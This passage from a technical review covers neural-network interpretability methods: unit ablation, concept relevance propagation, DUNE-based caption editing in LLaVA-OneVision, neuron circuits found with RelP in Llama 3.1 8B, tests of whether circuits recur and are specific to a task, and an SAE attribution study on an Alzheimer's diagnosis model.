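The ranking step is needed because the units with the clearest labels are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this in three image classifiers, using class selectivity as the measure of clarity. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on new images rose. The rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network for small photographs, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than others.

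But an average over all images can hide a large effect on one class. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on just one of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measures the drop for each class separately. It reports that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but significantly lowers accuracy for some classes.

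Removing a unit can help with one class while harming others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Four other units had so little effect that they could probably be deleted. A single influence score for each unit would hide the differences between classes, so the results of a sensitivity analysis depend as much on which output is measured as on which method is used.

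Later studies also disagree about selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a study that confirmed the result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are removed together. Redundancy could explain the difference. Another study found that units selective for the orientation of edges mattered more than other units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites an experiment in which training networks to be less class-selective made them more robust to corrupted images. Class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's influence, though it isn't the same as monosemanticity.

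A unit's large influence can be a bad sign, because a network that depends heavily on a few units may have memorised its training data. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as more units were removed. Among 192 networks trained with different settings, robustness to such removals had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

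In 2020, Bau and colleagues combined labels from Network Dissection with interventions. They found that units for particular objects were important to a classifier's recognition of scenes. In an image generator, they could add or remove objects by switching small sets of units on or off. This is stronger evidence for a label than a matching set of pictures, because the intervention produces a change that the label predicts.

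### Following one concept back to the input

Researchers may also want to know which parts of an image affected the output through a particular concept. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backward, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it. Concept relevance propagation does the same, but lets only the shares of one or a few chosen units continue towards the input. The result is a map of the pixels that affected the output through those units.

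Suppose a picture contains a clock and a cauliflower, and the neuron's value is 7. The clock's strokes contribute 3, the cauliflower's florets 3 and brightness 1, so a map for the whole neuron would highlight both objects. Restricting the calculation to the clock subunit gives 3 for the strokes, 0 for the florets and 0.5 for brightness, so the cauliflower largely disappears from the map.

Concept relevance propagation can make this distinction only if the chosen unit isn't polysemantic. It also lets researchers choose example images by how much a unit contributed to an answer rather than how active it was, which avoids examples in which the unit is very active but doesn't influence the answer.

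### Removing objects from captions

Bağcı and colleagues used DUNE's subunits to make a captioning model leave out an object. The model, LLaVA-OneVision, accepts a picture and text and produces text. For each picture they carried out three steps:

1. Ask a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and compute activation times gradient for every subunit. The output is the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No".
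2. Select the smallest set of subunits that supplies a chosen share of the total positive attribution.
3. Change those subunits' activations and ask the model to describe the picture.

The subunits don't need labels because the question supplies the concept. The researchers choose the subunits with a yes-or-no question but measure the effect on a description, which makes the test harder.

The researchers tested 2,960 combinations of picture and object, covering 37 types of object. Another language model judged whether the new caption still mentioned the target object. They also counted how many of the other objects named in the original caption remained. To get a score, they multiplied the share of targets removed by the share of other objects kept, and then by 100. A caption that names no objects scores 0, since it keeps none of the other objects.

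When the researchers set the selected activations to zero, DUNE achieved the highest score, 38.89, which would correspond to about 62% removal and 62% retention if the two were equal. At several levels of removal, editing with DUNE kept more of the other objects than editing the original neurons or the features of four SAEs. This supports the idea that subunits allow more precise edits.

The edits are fairly imprecise. The best result came from zeroing every subunit with a positive attribution, not just a few for the target object. In one example, removing a car also removed the windshield and the intersection from the caption. In others, the model called a train a tractor and a dog a bird, so it still described something in the object's place. Part of the advantage over SAEs may come from DUNE's exact sum, since an SAE's reconstruction error can change a caption before anyone edits a feature.

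The retention score may be slightly too low, because it is based on whether the original words appear. A caption that changes "couch" to "sofa" would score lower even though it still mentions the object.

### Finding the neurons behind a grammatical choice

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers need SAE features to find small circuits. They skipped the separation step and looked for circuits among the ordinary neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The answer depended heavily on how they measured influence.

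The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" rather than "do". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units and 40 new pairs to test the resulting circuit. In most patterns, each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

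The output m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_model is the normal output and m_none is the output when every unit has its average activation. If these are 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which should give a value close to 0 on the same scale. They call this second measure completeness, although a lower value is better.

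Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had mostly used the outputs of MLP blocks as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, where the basis is privileged. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

### Why the influence measure changed the result

With integrated gradients, the neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than the SAE features did. Arora and colleagues then switched to relevance patching, or RelP, which multiplies a change in activation by a modified gradient:

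RelP = (a − a′) · ∂m_lin/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the sentence and a′ is its activation on the paired sentence. The output m_lin comes from a version of the model in which parts of the nonlinear calculation stay fixed at their current values. This version produces the same output as the original model on the sentence, but different gradients.

For example, Llama's neurons use the function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the function's value is 0.73, but its ordinary gradient is 0.93, so activation times gradient overstates the contribution. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, which makes the gradient 0.73 and the product equal to the function's value. At x = −1, the function's value is −0.27, but activation times the ordinary gradient is only −0.07. RelP again gives the correct value.

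RelP also freezes the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation layer divides its input. When two activations are multiplied, RelP halves both of their scores so that they add up to the product. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but activation times gradient gives each a score of 6. RelP reduces each score to 3.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. It only slightly improved circuits built from SAE features for MLP outputs, and didn't improve circuits built from SAE features for the residual stream. The neurons therefore caught up with the SAE features, although the model and the SAEs hadn't changed.

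The size of a circuit depends on how the units are ranked as well as on the units themselves. Suppose 200 neurons are enough for a behaviour, but a noisy method ranks one of them 2,000th. A circuit built from the top of the list would need 2,000 neurons to include it. Researchers could easily mistake this ranking error for evidence that the behaviour involves 2,000 neurons.

The same argument applies to the new result, because a better ranking method for SAE features, or better SAEs, could put SAE features ahead again. Another limitation is that RelP freezes the attention weights, so it doesn't measure a neuron's effect on which tokens the model attends to. But the researchers tested the final circuits on the original model, so the high faithfulness isn't an artefact of the frozen parts.

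Their conclusion held when they ranked units without paired sentences, using zero as the baseline. But the result is still mainly about sparsity, because a circuit of 200 neurons can control the choice of verb even if each neuron also does unrelated things in other sentences.

### Labels and interventions on a question about capitals

To see whether the influential neurons were interpretable, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the output. From these, they picked 23 whose existing automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

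They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's most likely answer for five of the six groups, all except the one labelled "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. Changing only its activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So a single neuron can have a consistent and fairly specific effect.

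The labels are less convincing than the interventions. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of the 257 neurons partly because the descriptions made sense, and some fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A full account of the answer would also have to explain the other neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

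### Do circuits recur, and are they specific to a task?

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test without showing how the model generally does a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore also tests whether circuits are consistent, meaning they use mostly the same units on different examples of a task, and specific, meaning they matter more for their own task than for others.

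The researchers studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the units with the highest attributions. A task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing another task's circuit.

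The table gives the median reuse and the average gap with the top 10% of units selected. EAP-IG is a method based on integrated gradients.

| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

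Circuits of large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. For example, removing the circuit for addition might hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. Many of these circuits contained the same MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples.

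SAE features didn't solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, they were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about equally specific. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can work about as well as SAE features, but it means both kinds of circuit have the same weakness.

The low reuse is compatible with the circuit of 200 neurons. The top 10% in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per example, and even the smallest circuits Li and Subramani tested had more than 2,000. Many neurons ranked that low may have tiny effects and be unlikely to recur. The agreement task also used sentences with the same few patterns, while the science questions vary much more. Neither study tests whether a circuit of about 200 neurons would work across such varied questions.

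We should also expect some inconsistency from neurons with specific meanings. A "Texas" neuron should matter for a question about Dallas but not for one about Oakland. If researchers grouped neurons by role, such as "the state in question", they might find the same roles recurring across questions that depend on different neurons. This would be a good use for labels if they are accurate enough to define the groups.

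The circuit that researchers find also depends on the influence measure they use. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23 for large components and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 would mean identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for large components. Researchers who claim that certain units form "the circuit" for a behaviour should therefore specify how they ranked the units.

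Specific neurons also didn't always have a measurable effect. In one task, the model has to work out who received something in a sentence about two people, and removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Influence scores for individual examples therefore still need to be confirmed by intervening on new examples.

### An attempt in a clinical language model

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) combined SAE features and attribution in ModernBERT, a language model that read text based on patients' clinical data and test results to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The model distinguished patients with Alzheimer's from people without it with 72% accuracy.

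The researchers trained SAEs on the model's last layer and calculated six kinds of attribution, with and without the SAEs. They also trained another network to combine the six sets of scores into one. They mainly wanted to know whether separated features would make explanations more stable, meaning that similar inputs or outputs get similar explanations.

The combined scores became more stable when the method used SAE features. In the Alzheimer's group, a measure of their instability relative to changes in the input fell from 5.05 to 1.62. For activation times gradient, it barely changed, from 5.61 to 5.63. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the SAE mainly helps methods that learn their explanations, so separating the features doesn't automatically make ordinary influence scores more stable.

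An explanation can be stable without being accurate. For example, one that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. Minimising the printed formula for training the combining network would reward greater instability, so the formula may contain a misprint.

The results need more checking before anyone could use them to choose medical tests. For the Alzheimer's group, two versions of the method each produced a list of three especially informative sources, and only the Functional Activities Questionnaire was on both. Without further training, the diagnostic model was only 55% accurate on a second group of patients from Latin America, so even a faithful explanation there would often explain a wrong diagnosis.

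The researchers also asked ChatGPT to assess the highlighted text. It found more clinically meaningful information in the versions that used an SAE, while the version without one often highlighted irrelevant features, such as counts of instructions. This suggests that the SAE made the explanations more plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model. Removing the highlighted information to see whether the diagnosis changes would test more directly whether the explanations are right.
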